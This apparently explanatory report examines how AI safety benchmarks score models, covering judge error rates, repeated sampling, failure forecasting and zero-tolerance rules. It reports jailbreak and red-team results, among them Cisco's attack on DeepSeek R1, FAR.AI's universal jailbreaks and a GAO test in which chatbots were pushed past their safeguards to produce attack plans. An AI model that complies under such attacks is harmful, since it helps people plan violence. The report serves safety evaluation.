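Evidence that this happens is suggestive but inconclusive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, which are filters that screen prompts for a chatbot. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts, but only 33.8% of 145 that the researchers had written themselves. Chance can't explain a gap of 57 percentage points. The filter may have learned the published prompts, or the new ones may just have been harder, because the published prompts were openly harmful while the new ones hid the harm in a context that the filter had to understand.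 Golchin and Wetter similarly found that chat models were far more compliant with harmful requests that lacked obvious warning words.

A better experiment would compare published and secret prompts from the same source, which AILuminate makes possible. MLCommons drew its practice and official sets at random from one collection. Ghosh and colleagues explain that it publishes a tenth of the practice set and keeps the official set confidential. If a model did much better on the published prompts than on the official ones, a difference in difficulty could not be the reason. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to look for the same effect.

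### Asking the same question again

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a user who gets a refusal can keep asking. The amount of variation depends partly on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word, though small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the result. Higher temperatures make its choices more random.

Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label in the 20 runs. The average share of such requests fell from 25% to 11% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, so some of the variation came from borderline cases. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B,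 a single response matched the majority label for 92.5% of requests.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and more at higher temperatures. This works well for finding out what a model usually does, but less well for a zero-tolerance rule, because a majority vote would still label a model that complies three times in 20 as a "refusal."

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) tested four models for these occasional failures, using about 225 prompts, five per risk category. At temperature 0 and with three samples per prompt, 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. But when a prompt passes all three times, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 63%. Broadwater then sampled each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Many prompts that had looked safe now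 failed occasionally, even at temperature 0, and the estimated failure rates stabilized only after 20 to 50 samples. Models that had scored similarly with three samples differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates, and the ranking of the models changed.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), a companion paper, gives more detailed figures for 90 prompts in 18 categories. With three samples per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989. With 100 samples per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%, respectively.

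The extra samples can't fully explain the gap between the short and long tests. If the prompts, settings and judge stay the same, the expected failure rate is the same with three samples as with 100, and the extra samples only make the estimate more precise. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A response that neither refuses clearly nor gives harmful help earns half a point in the short test but counts as a full failure in the long one. Scoring Gemma's 100-sample results by the short test's rules gives about 0.88, still well below the short test's 0.978, so something else must have differed between the two runs. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. If only harmful responses count, the two failure rates are 5.4% and 1.3%.

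Repeating prompts can increase the number that fail at least once. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will show no failures in three samples 86% of the time, but in 100 samples less than 1% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 plainly worded requests from AdvBench to Llama 2-7B, an old model with a reputation for refusing. None succeeded on the first attempt. When they repeated each request 100 times without changing the wording, a judge that looked only for phrases of refusal counted all 50 requests as successes. A stricter judge, an AI model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 25.

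The first result and the stricter judge's count are compatible. If every response had a 0.7% chance of being a failure, 50 single responses would all pass about 70% of the time, and 100 responses to one request would include at least one failure about half the time. But a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless responses would produce the same pattern from a model that never failed. Such mistakes matter more when a tester collects more responses per prompt.

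A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between adding prompts and repeating each prompt more times. New prompts are better for estimating a category's average failure rate, because repetition cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of prompts. Repetition is worthwhile when the concern is a persistent user who needs a prompt to work only once.

### Forecasting failures at the scale of real use

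A popular chatbot receives far more requests in an hour than any benchmark contains. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to use a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger collection would be.

Their method first estimates the probability, which can be very small, that each test prompt produces the harmful behavior. Two prompts that both drew refusals might have probabilities of one in a million and one in 50, but a pass-or-fail mark would treat them alike. The researchers then keep the ten highest probabilities and measure how quickly they rise toward the top of the list. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests a regular pattern. If *p* is the probability expected for the most dangerous of *n* prompts, then −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. The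 researchers therefore fit a straight line to −log(−log *p*) against log *n* and extend it to larger *n*.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a success probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000. The forecast success probability for the worst prompt in 100,000 is therefore about 1.7%, although a tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

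To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made predictions from small subsets and compared them with the worst prompt in larger ones. In extrapolations from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and test sizes, 72% were. The average error over all settings was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

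These results are good for such a difficult problem, but they come from favorable conditions. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model. Real harmful answers can take many forms, and estimating their probability requires repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment that used such sampling, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behavior, as attackers do once they learn what works. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, but going from a test with 1,000 prompts to a service with a billion queries would require a factor of a million.

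### Fifty prompts for DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones and reportedly cost far less to train. On January 31 (date inferred from Fortune, 2025), the network equipment company Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published a safety test of R1 that cost less than $50. They ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench, with temperature set to 0, and software and human reviewers checked the responses. The program found a successful jailbreak for all 50 prompts, an attack success rate of 100%.

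Cisco probably left out copyright when it drew its 50 prompts from HarmBench. Its summary mentions six categories, although its description of the method mentions HarmBench's seven, and the list of harmful outputs in Fortune covers every category except copyright. A random draw of 50 from all 400 text prompts would almost certainly have included some of the 100 about copyright. The table shows the average number of prompts per category in a random draw of 50 from the other six categories. For comparison, it also shows an actual random draw of 50 from all seven, which *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) reports.

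| Category | Prompts in HarmBench | Expected in 50, without copyright | Actual draw in *When Skills Meet Safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 67 | 11.2 | 7 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 10.8 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 9.3 | 8 |
| Harassment | 25 | 4.2 | 5 |
| General harm | 22 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Copyright | 100 | none | 13 |

Fifty successes in 50 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that this attack succeeds on at least 94% of such prompts, by the same reasoning that gives an upper bound after a clean result. Four successes out of four, which is roughly what the harassment category would have contributed, give a lower bound of only 47%. The test therefore supports the claim that R1 had very little resistance to this attack in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about harassment or general harm taken separately. A later DeepSeek model seems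 to have had the same weakness. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organization FAR.AI, reports near-total success against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Cisco ran the same test on other companies' models. The attack succeeded on 26% of prompts for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Futurism reported 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1, two prompts fewer than for R1. If o1's 26% applied equally to all six categories, o1 would have passed fewer than one of them on average under zero tolerance, and its pass-or-fail results would have looked nearly the same as R1's.

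## How much of the verdict comes from the judge?

In Nguyen and colleagues' test of Llama 2, one judge counted twice as many successful attacks as a stricter one. Judges can disagree like this because they define failure differently or because one misapplies its own definition. A reader who sees only passes and fails cannot tell how much of the result comes from either cause and how much from the model's behavior.

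### What counts as a failure

Under the broadest definition, any answer to a harmful request is a failure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) explains that early jailbreak studies used a crude version of this definition, counting an attack as successful if the response did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. This check is inexpensive and repeatable, but a response can avoid every stock phrase and still give the user nothing useful.

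ForbiddenQuestions also fails almost any response that answers the question. HarmEval fails any response that is ethically concerning, while JailbreakBench fails only those that give specific harmful details. Other methods give the response a score. HEx-PHI's judge rates from 1 to 5 how far the response complies with a request that breaks a provider's usage policy. StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are. JADES, the most elaborate method in Mu's comparison, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each.

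Suppose a user asks how criminals exploit data breaches to learn private information, and the model explains the general mechanism without giving any steps. If all three judges apply their criteria correctly, ForbiddenQuestions' judge should fail the response, JailbreakBench's should pass it, and HarmEval's could do either.

The definition also determines what counts as a mistake. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested seven automated judges on responses to harmful prompts in Chinese. In one response, the model accurately translated a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers as scaremongering. The benchmark's policy counts a translation that reproduces harmful content as unsafe, so the judge YuFeng-XGuard was wrong to pass it. The judge would presumably have been right under JailbreakBench's definition.

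### False alarms and missed failures

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 prompts without a false alarm, so it fails the category 63% of the time. With 300 prompts, it fails 95% of the time. In the running example, with 100 prompts in each of twelve categories, it would pass 4.4 categories on average, the same as a model with a true failure rate of 1% and a perfect judge. For a perfectly safe model to have a 95% chance of passing all twelve, the judge could wrongly flag only about one safe response in 23,000.

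Missed failures, by contrast, make a model more likely to pass. If the judge raises no false alarms, a model that fails on 3% of prompts passes a 100-prompt category 5% of the time when the judge catches every failure and 22% of the time when it catches only half.

Real judges make both kinds of mistake. If *p* is the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, the judge will flag this share of all responses on average:

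*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

The chance of passing is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. The last row of the table uses the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured for WildGuard, which had the fewest false alarms of the seven judges they tested.

| Judge | Safe responses flagged | Failures caught | Chance that a perfectly safe model passes 100 prompts | Chance that a model with a 3% failure rate passes |
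|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Raises false alarms | 1% | 100% | 37% | 2% |
| Misses half of failures | 0% | 50% | 100% | 22% |
| WildGuard | 3.1% | 23% | 4% | 2% |

The two kinds of mistake do not cancel out. With WildGuard's error rates, both models nearly always fail, and the verdict hardly distinguishes them.

### How often real judges are wrong

Yang and colleagues tested seven judges on difficult material. They disguised harmful requests in 21 ways, such as role-play and encoding, and collected about 35,500 responses from four models. The judges wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe responses and caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe ones. Most of the judges disagreed with the reference labels much less often on undisguised requests. The labels are also imperfect, since AI models assigned most of them and experts checked only samples.

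The worst results came from disguises that worked on both the model and the judge. In one, the first characters of separate pieces of text spell out the harmful answer. This disguise produced unsafe responses 91% of the time, but no judge detected more than 26% of them, and one detected only 1.3%. A tester who relied on that judge could easily conclude that the attack seldom works.

Two older judges erred in opposite directions. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. A judge that looked for refusal phrases wrongly flagged 64% of harmless responses and missed 9% of harmful ones. Llama Guard, a purpose-built safety model, wrongly flagged 9% and missed 61%. The best judge overall, Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt, wrongly flagged 12% and missed 5.5%. The experts agreed with one another only about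 95% of the time, so even a human judge may not be accurate enough for a zero-tolerance rule.

Newer methods have improved on this, but not enough. JADES did best in Mu's comparison of six methods, with false-alarm rates of 5.8% on one set of human-labeled responses and 3.9% on another. The second set contains no refusals, so it is harder to judge than a safe model's usual responses. Suppose a judge never misreads a plain refusal but wrongly flags 3.9% of other safe responses. A perfectly safe model that refuses 95 of 100 prompts and answers five harmlessly would fail the category 18% of the time. An equally safe model that refuses 50 and answers 50 harmlessly would fail 86% of the time, only because it refuses less often.

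Agreement between judges can be misleading when failures are rare. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper on training models to resist attacks, two judges agreed on 90% of 400 responses. But one flagged 62 responses and the other flagged 49, with only 36 in common. Most of their agreement came from responses that neither flagged.

Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and the labelers considered 5,205 (78%) harmless. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. For some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but usually wrong, so using a panel of judges does not reliably correct these errors.

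The 78% comes from responses to attacks on four open models and does not apply to safety tests in general. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. On one model, this attack appeared the most successful of those tested, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They did not label responses that the first judge had passed, so the study cannot show how many failures that judge missed.

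### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can work backward from the observed failure rate to the true one:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If a judge flags 5% of all responses, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, the estimated true failure rate is 3.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent formula for accuracy, with the judge's error rates estimated from a human-labeled sample. The correction requires a measured failure rate, so it cannot be applied to a result reported only as "fail."

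A threshold rule can also allow for the judge's errors. In Yang and colleagues' tests, YuFeng-XGuard wrongly flagged 12.4% of safe responses and caught 63.5% of unsafe ones. With those error rates, a perfectly safe model would usually exceed a 10% limit on failures, such as the one in China's standard. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with the share of responses the judge would flag if the model's true failure rate were exactly 10%. Here that share is 17.5%. The method then lowers the limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. If people had labeled only 50 unsafe and 200 safe responses, and the judge had marked 1,000, the new limit would be about 13.4%. The judge would flag 12.4% of a perfectly safe model's responses on average, only about one percentage point below that limit.

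Comparing models seems to avoid the problem, since the same judge marks them all. If its error rates are the same for every model and it flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, a model with a higher true failure rate will also have a higher observed rate on average. Ghosh and colleagues make a similar argument for AILuminate. They consider the judge the largest source of error in their scores and designed it to miss as few failures as possible, so it has a high false-alarm rate. The error band on a model's score can span several of the five grades. But because the reference model's score has the same bias, they expect much of the effect on grades to cancel out.

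The judge's errors can change a model's grade even when the same judge scores the reference model. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts and the reference model fails on 2%. The ratio is 0.5, just low enough for a grade of "Very Good." If the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of safe responses, the observed rates are about 2% and 3%, and the ratio of 0.67 earns only "Good." The top grade, "Excellent," requires an observed rate of no more than 0.1%, so with a 1% false-alarm rate, even a model that never fails would almost never earn it.

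A judge's error rates may also differ between models. If two models both fail on 5% of prompts, but the judge catches 60% of one model's failures and 30% of the other's, their observed failure rates will be 3% and 1.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates to correct both models can make such a comparison worse. Fiedler had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology exam questions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.09 at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A shared correction put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that made the result look certain. The same arithmetic applies to safety results, although the experiment did not test safety.

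### Five prompt sets and five scoring methods

To separate the effects of prompts and judges, Khan and Hadfield-Menell recombined the prompts and scoring methods of five safety benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. They gave every benchmark's prompts to 13 open models and scored the responses with all five methods, for 25 combinations of prompt set and scoring method. Each model answered each prompt once, and every method scored that same response, so differences between methods could not come from chance variation in the models' answers.

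ForbiddenQuestions' own method marked 97% of the responses to its prompts unsafe. For the same responses, StrongREJECT's method marked about 45% unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. ForbiddenQuestions' method also marked nearly all responses to the other benchmarks' prompts unsafe. This left almost no differences between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded the method when they ranked them.

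One paper measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when either the scoring method or the prompts changed and the other stayed fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when the scoring method changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. The scoring method mattered more for eight of the 13 models. The paper calls this result suggestive rather than conclusive because it tested so few models. A scoring method includes the judge model, its instructions and the cutoff for a failure, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

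Methods with stricter definitions gave more consistent results across prompt sets, and JailbreakBench's method varied least. The methods disagreed most about responses to the prompts HarmEval selected for toxic wording, and least about responses to StrongREJECT's prompts, which ask for specific, checkable information.

The models at the extremes mostly kept their places. Gemma 2 always ranked between 11 and 13, where 13 is the safest. Two "abliterated" models, modified to stop them from refusing, always ranked between 1 and 4. Models in the middle moved much more, especially those that developers had adapted for a specialty. WiroAI-Finance's ranks spanned nine positions, and another finance model and a medical model each spanned six. These ranges reflect changes in both prompts and scoring methods, so not all of the movement comes from the judge.

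Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For each of ten categories, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. They compared this with the average correlation between that category and the others within the same benchmark. If a category's name means the same thing in every benchmark, the correlation across benchmarks should be higher.

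| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories met this standard, all narrowly. For privacy, a model's rank depended more on the benchmark than on the category. Many of the most disputed responses discussed a harmful subject without clearly helping anyone, or refused and then explained at length. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this analysis as exploratory because they matched categories by name, and two benchmarks may test different things under "privacy." It is still a good reason not to combine privacy verdicts from different benchmarks as if they measured the same behavior.

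### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

A judge's verdicts can change even when its definition of failure stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of them defined a harmful response as one with specific information that would enable the harm. Zhang varied whether the judge had to assess each claim separately or give an overall judgment, and whether it was told that it was an expert, then wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. Sonnet used each set to mark six models' responses to the 400 text requests in HarmBench.

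DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Most of this came from small changes to the wording of the judge's instructions, which alone moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. Calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator" generally produced higher rates, for no obvious reason.

The rankings changed less than the rates. Zhang compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.89, which means that fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models, on average, changed order between two sets of instructions. Most of the changes were among models with similar rates. GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet under some instructions and safer under others.

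Averaged over the six models, the overall failure rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a swing of about 12 points. Most of that swing came from copyright, where it is often debatable whether a response is harmful. The copyright rate swung by 39.6 points, and because copyright accounts for a quarter of HarmBench's prompts, this alone can move the overall rate by 9.9 points. No other category swung by more than 5.4 points, and the swing was zero for harassment, where the judge found no harmful responses. For chemical and biological threats, the swing was only 4.3 points, but with 56 prompts that amounts to two or three responses per model, enough to turn a pass into a fail under zero tolerance.

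Changing the judge model as well reduced the average tau to 0.74. Zhang divided the instructions among three judges, and GLM-5 flagged the most responses. But GLM-5 received all the instructions containing the wording that also made Sonnet stricter, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the judge model. No humans labeled the responses, so we also don't know which instructions gave the most accurate results.

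### Differences that survive a change of judge

Neither experiment suggests that safety scores are arbitrary. In Zhang's results, DeepSeek V3's lowest rate, 13.3%, was well above GPT-4.1's highest, 5.2%, and MiniMax M2 never exceeded 4.2%. DeepSeek V3 therefore ranked last under all 12 sets of instructions. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the two abliterated models ranked below Gemma 2 in every combination used for ranking. This was expected, since removing a model's refusals should make it less safe, but it shows that quite different scoring methods can detect the same large difference.

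Zero tolerance would still hide the gap between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, because at their observed rates of 5.2% and 13.3%, each would fail a 100-prompt category more than 99% of the time.

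## What does it mean when most models fail every category?

Under a zero-tolerance rule, every model in a test could easily fail every category, not just GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Uniform failure has at least four possible causes, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models are equally unsafe. The models may all be poor, or the rule may be nearly impossible to pass. The judge may flag almost everything, as the ForbiddenQuestions scorer did when it marked 97% of responses unsafe. Or the models may refuse plain harmful requests but comply under attacks that no current defense can stop.

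### Failure rates of 5% and 30%

Suppose two models take the running example's test, with twelve categories and 100 prompts in each. One fails on 5% of prompts and the other on 30%. The 5% model has a 0.6% chance of passing any one category, so it fails all twelve 93% of the time. The 30% model's chance of passing even one category is less than one in 100 trillion. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing a model fail all twelve categories should then put the probability of the higher rate at only 52%. The failure counts would distinguish the two models, since one would have about 60 failures in 1,200 responses and the other about 360.

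When most models fail every category, the results show a floor effect, a loss of information that occurs when a test is so hard, or so strictly marked, that nearly everyone gets the lowest score. Several published sets of results would show this effect under a zero-tolerance rule, where one unsafe response fails a category. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* reports average safety scores from 86.2% for the best model down to 52.4% for the worst. With 100 prompts per category, a model with either of those scores in every category would fail them all. Even on misinformation, where the 20 models averaged 95.7%, a model with that score would pass a 100-prompt category only about 1% of the time.

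The same test can be too easy or too hard to separate models, depending on how it is scored. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* describes some of the prompt sets in HELM Safety as saturated, meaning that most models do so well that their scores hardly differ. Under its strict marking, pass rates on those sets are between 92% and 94%. A model with a 94% pass rate would get through 100 such prompts without a failure about one time in 500. Averaging the responses therefore puts most models near the top of the scale, while failing a model for a single bad response anywhere in the set puts most at the bottom.

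A row of fails also hides where each model is weak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives attack success rates for three Anthropic models in ten harm categories. On child safety, attacks succeeded 10.78% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% of the time against Fable 5.1. With 100 attempts per category, both models would almost certainly fail child safety, and the verdicts wouldn't show that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about twice as often. Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three on criminal and economic harms, where attacks succeeded 13.52% of the time. A developer needs these rates to decide what to fix first.

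### Why such a model has no finite score

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, tries to get more from a table of passes and fails by allowing for the difficulty of each item. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of passing an item is

*P*(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*))

where θ is the ability of the test taker and *z* is the difficulty of the item. When θ equals *z*, the chance is 50%. The usual way to estimate θ is to find the value that makes the observed results most probable.

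A model that fails every category has no finite best estimate of θ, because lowering θ always makes that result more probable. If all twelve categories have a difficulty of 0, a model with θ = −2 has a 22% chance of failing all twelve. The chance is 80% at θ = −4 and 97% at θ = −6. A model that passes every category has no finite best estimate either, because raising θ always makes that result more probable.

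Stanford's page on *HarmBench* fits a Rasch model to 32,400 responses, from 81 AI models to 400 prompts each. One of the 81 got the same mark on every prompt, so it has no finite score, and the page plots it at the edge of the chart. The other 80 have finite scores because the analysis uses individual prompts. If the tester had first reduced the 400 prompts to seven zero-tolerance verdicts, many more models would probably have received the same mark on every verdict.

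A statistician can get a finite score by adding a prior, an assumption about how ability varies among models. But a prior can't recover differences that the tester discarded, so two models with identical rows will still receive identical scores. The prior will also largely determine how far those scores fall below the others.

If the judge is right, uniform failure shows that no tested model met the bar. That is useful to a buyer or regulator who needs the bar met, and it refutes any developer's claim to have met it. But it doesn't show how far each model fell short.

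### Telling the explanations apart

Readers can tell the four explanations apart from the failure counts, the results for requests made without an attack, and a sample of flagged responses checked by hand.

| Explanation | Failure counts | Plain requests | Flagged responses, checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the models are poor | High | Many failures | Mostly real failures |
| The rule is nearly impossible to pass | Low, perhaps a few per hundred | Few failures | Mostly real failures |
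| The judge flags almost everything | High for every model | Many flagged | Mostly harmless |
| The attacks beat every defense | High under attack | Few failures | Mostly real failures |

A tester can calculate how strict the rule is before testing any model. In the running example, a model must answer 1,200 prompts without a failure to pass all twelve categories. To have an even chance of doing so, it needs a failure rate of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. If no existing model is that reliable on such prompts, the tester already knows that few models will pass every category.

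The other checks require data, which a test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI provides. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 with 72 requests for help in each of five categories of attack: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They first sent every request ten times without trying to bypass the models' safeguards, and counted a request as a failure if any of the ten responses was harmful.

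They then tried combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. A computer assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They tested each combination on eight requests per category, then 24, then all 72, and it advanced to the next stage only if it worked on at least half. A combination that got harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in a category counted as a universal jailbreak, one that a user can reuse.

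| Model | Plain requests with a harmful answer, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and Sol did equally well on plain requests, but only Gemini failed under these attacks. Its failures therefore reflect weak defenses against jailbreaks, whereas Grok complied with some requests without a jailbreak. Sol and Fable 5 withstood all 1,500 combinations, so some current defenses can stop these attacks.

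The judge also flagged few safe responses in a separate check. People labeled 200 responses from two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review considered none of them harmful. The automated judge had flagged two, both among GPT-5.5's 100 responses. Even this few false alarms could make a safe model fail under a zero-tolerance rule. If the judge had a 2% chance of flagging each safe response, a model that gave no harmful responses would pass a 100-prompt category only 13% of the time.

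An early version of MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark grades a system on ordinary test prompts, then applies widely known jailbreaks and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap," both overall and for each harm. A large gap suggests that the attacks cause many of the failures, but a small one is harder to interpret because a model that already fails most ordinary prompts has little room to get worse. A model whose failure rate rises from 1% to 30% has a gap of 29 percentage points, while a model that goes from 90% to 95% has a gap of only five and is clearly worse.

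### Scorecards that come close

The Canadian audit described earlier found harmful results in all six categories it tested, which comes close to total failure. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy ran 420 attacks as conversations of several turns, in English and French, and counted an attack as successful if the product generated the harmful content in full. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both through their services for programmers and through their public chat windows, which may add filters and other protections. It tested Meta AI only through the chat window, because Meta offered no service for programmers at the time. The audit therefore covered seven systems, with ten attacks per system in each category if the Centre divided them evenly.

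A system that gave way to 35% of attacks, the average across the audit, would withstand ten out of ten only about 1% of the time. But the systems differed widely. In its policy memo, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy describes four levels of protection. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, and ChatGPT was in between.

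The audit's headline finding pools the products, so it doesn't show how many of them the attacks succeeded against. If the attacks were evenly divided, no product faced more than 120, so the 145 successful attacks must have involved at least two products. A table with four rows of fails would add information that the headline doesn't contain.

The test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, in which eight of ten chatbots helped users plan violent attacks, is a similar case. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers used 18 scenarios, and the other two chatbots, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused most of the time. Those two may still have helped occasionally, so a zero-tolerance rule might have failed all ten and hidden how they differed from the other eight.

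Gray Swan's public contests are the clearest example of how no model can pass when a single successful attempt counts as a failure. From November 16 to 27, 2026, participants tried to break 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. Every model therefore failed at least once, even though attempts succeeded 38 times as often on the easiest model as on the hardest. Participants made 5.7 million attempts. If they spread them evenly, each model faced about 240,000, and Terra failed about 700 times. In a test of only 100 such attempts, Terra would have a 74% chance of no failures.

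### Four platforms, one test each

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, released the results of covert tests it ran that spring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that all four produced them. Two platforms supplied information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to obtain, though GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

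GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, rather than an automated judge, to check whether the plans were feasible. Its prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, deleted information or suspended accounts, but investigators then got around them with common techniques. Real failures after initial resistance suggest that the attacks were beating the models' defenses, not that the models had none or that the judge was flagging everything.

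The results table lists the platforms only as A, B, C and D, with a check mark for each. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that investigators assigned the scenarios at random and ran the test once on each platform. One success in one trial shows that a platform can fail, but it is very little evidence of how often, since the 95% lower bound on the success rate is only 5%. Even if the platforms were named, they could not be ranked, because a platform that produced a bombing plan and one that produced a plan to attack the grid faced different tasks, and one trial can't separate the difficulty of the task from the strength of the safeguards.

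Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports the companies' objection that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have given the same information. This is a fair objection to a claim about added danger, but it does not affect the finding that the safeguards failed. GAO itself writes that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. A control group would have tested that directly. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also noted that GAO had used a paid US account, which the company considers lower risk and moderates differently. The companies said they had strengthened their protections since the tests.

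The platforms also reacted differently afterward. One locked GAO's account, but only after handing over the information. Another erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake. These differences could matter a great deal in a real investigation, but each platform got the same check mark.

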